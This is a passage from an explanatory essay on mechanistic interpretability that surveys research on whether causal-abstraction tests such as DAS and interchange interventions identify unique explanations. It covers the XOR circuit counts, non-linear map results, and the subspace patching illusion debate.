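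DAS therefore searches for directions that produce the desired output when swapped, which may not be the directions that carry the variable when the network runs normally.

### How many explanations pass?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network that computed XOR perfectly. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list its possible explanations.

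They searched in two ways. In the first, they ran every subset of neurons and connections as a separate network and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations on ordinary inputs. In the second, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

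| Question | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 sets of labels per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network implement? | both formulas tested |
| Where does it implement them? | 159 mappings in total |

They repeated the experiment with other networks and logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they could list circuits only for the last few layers, where they found 3,209.

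Some of these explanations are counted separately but differ only slightly. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets of labels, two of which differ only in whether one neuron computes OR or copies its first input. That neuron's first input is "not both", which is false only when the network's inputs are both 1, and its second is "neither", which is true only when they are both 0. The two labels give different outputs only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true. No ordinary input can produce that combination, but an interchange intervention could, by taking the first value from a run on (1, 1) and the second from a run on (0, 0). The first search didn't include such interventions.

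The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they did pass interchange interventions. The interventions used for the score replace one variable at a time, so replacing several at once from different inputs might rule out some of the mappings. Results from networks this small may also not apply to language models, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at larger scales.

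### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that solves the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
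2. Different inputs always have different activations at every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The map rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation. Because every input has its own activation, the map can handle each input separately, like a lookup table. When a swap combines numbers from two inputs, the inverse map can send the combination to any activation that leads to the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Without a swap, the inverse map restores the original activation, so the network still has to solve the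 task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One network had to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that both pairs were equal or both were unequal. With linear maps, the score for the variable "the first pair is equal" fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variable is easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave this evidence about location.

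They then used IOI, the task about Mary and John. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. When the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data, the IIA was low, as it would be for a lookup table. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new examples isn't enough if they closely resemble the old ones.

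The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, which the experiment doesn't test. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network, which suggests that they too can learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

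### The subspace patching illusion

Even a swap along a single direction can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

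Suppose a researcher replaces the activation's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The third unit still holds 1, and the output changes because the swap uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. From the output alone, it looks as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

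Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

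| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, so "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" calls it an illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments on the mechanism supported it. The paper also discusses another reading, in which the MLP block does represent name order, in two directions that normally cancel. It describes this as unlikely, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

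In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the third unit in the copying network also fails the test, even though everyone agrees that it carries the number. When they removed the disconnected part of that unit's direction, only 20% of the effect remained, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

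That figure depends on Wu and colleagues using the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both vectors have a component along it. The test therefore can't separate the good direction from the misleading one here, which supports the reply's doubts about the test, but for a different reason. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are arbitrary in this example, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP block with the residual stream.

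Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. The right name's lead over the other name can halve without changing the answer, for example if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would together reverse it. If researchers confirmed such cases, Wu and colleagues would call them evidence of latent causal structure.

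### Comparing a direction with the whole state

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) broadens the concern by showing that common interventions can produce activations unlike any that the network produces by itself. Some of these differences are harmless, while others activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

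*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. A whole-state swap involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. For example, if one part of the state raises a word's score by 3 and the rest lowers it by 2, swapping the whole state raises it by only 1. Ordinary DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to find the part that contributes 3.

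This happens often. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for swapping the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising its own, most of the excess disappeared. They also examined 4,630 places in six models where swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, and DAS found a direction with a significant effect at 4,300 of them. All these directions were linear, so restricting the map to linear functions doesn't solve the problem.

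By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspicious, since its effect was 47% and the whole activation's was −8%. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole state (141% against 124%), although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence for it. In the copying network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison doesn't detect it. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison doesn't settle what counts as an illusion. They recommend reporting both effects. They advise against counting the excess as evidence about the place, and against inferring that the network uses a place where only the learned direction has an effect.

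### Are prediction and control enough?

One response is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets us predict and control the network well enough for some purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but give the same predictions. They also interpret part of the reply about illusions as a version of this response, since a direction that DAS finds can be useful for changing behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use it.

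The other response is to require several independent kinds of evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Méloux and colleagues also favour combining criteria, including a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity identified a unique explanation.

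Joshi and colleagues take a position between these two. They argue that evidence usually identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one, and that researchers should claim only what all the explanations in that class share. For the XOR network, researchers could then claim that the hidden layer determines the answer, but not that it counts the 1s.

The pragmatic response works well when the purpose is narrow and future inputs resemble the tested ones. The leap-year network would give the same output for 1996 whether it applies the rule or has stored the answers, so someone who needs only that output can use either explanation. But anyone who uses the network for the year 2100, or edits the weights that check divisibility, needs to know which explanation is right.

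### What each test can exclude

The leap-year network also shows how the available tests differ. It stores answers for the years 1900 to 2030 and checks whether other years are divisible by four. Suppose a researcher proposes that one component produces every answer by checking divisibility.

| Test | What it can exclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the component's activation between members of the group | The component affects none of the answers, or only some | A learned direction may create the effect |
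| Find the mechanism on one group and test it on another | The explanation fits only the group used to find it | A large circuit may contain two mechanisms |
| Remove the component | The answers depend on it | A backup may produce the same answers |
| Use unfamiliar inputs | The explanation holds beyond the original data | It may fail on inputs nobody tried |
| Look for rival explanations | Rivals that make a wrong prediction | Nobody may have thought of the right one |

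Swaps are informative only if they change the value of the proposed variable. Swapping the component's activation between 1996 and 2096 is weak evidence, because both years are divisible by four and even an irrelevant component would pass the test. Putting the activation from 2095 into the run on 2096 changes the answer to "not a leap year", but putting it into the run on 1996 changes nothing, which shows that the two years were wrongly merged. Researchers should try many pairs, since the Causal Coarsening Theorem doesn't guarantee that one member of a group represents the others in a trained network.

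Testing for transfer would also reveal the merge if the researcher looked for the mechanism using only years after 2030, then tested it on earlier years. A researcher who used both groups to look for the mechanism could find one circuit that contains both the stored answers and the divisibility check, just as one circuit covered both arithmetic and boxes.

Removing the component would leave the answer for 1996 intact, which would also show that the group combines different mechanisms. But an answer can survive because of a backup, as with the vase that arrived both broken and late. And damage to both answers wouldn't establish a shared divisibility check if the removed component did something more general, such as reading the digits. The researcher should therefore check that unrelated tasks still work.

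Unfamiliar inputs can reveal errors that all these interventions miss, such as the network's wrong answer for 2100. But when an explanation relies on a learned map, a failure on new inputs can come from the map rather than the network, as it probably did with the unfamiliar names.

Searching for rival explanations is most useful when it finds an experiment on which two of them disagree. In the XOR network, "$P$ and not $Q$" and "count the 1s" both scored perfectly when the researcher tested each at its own location. Swapping only $h_2$ from input (1, 1) into input (0, 1) produces the state $(1, 1)$, which doesn't correspond to any count, so the counting explanation makes no prediction. "$P$ and not $Q$" correctly predicts an answer of 0.
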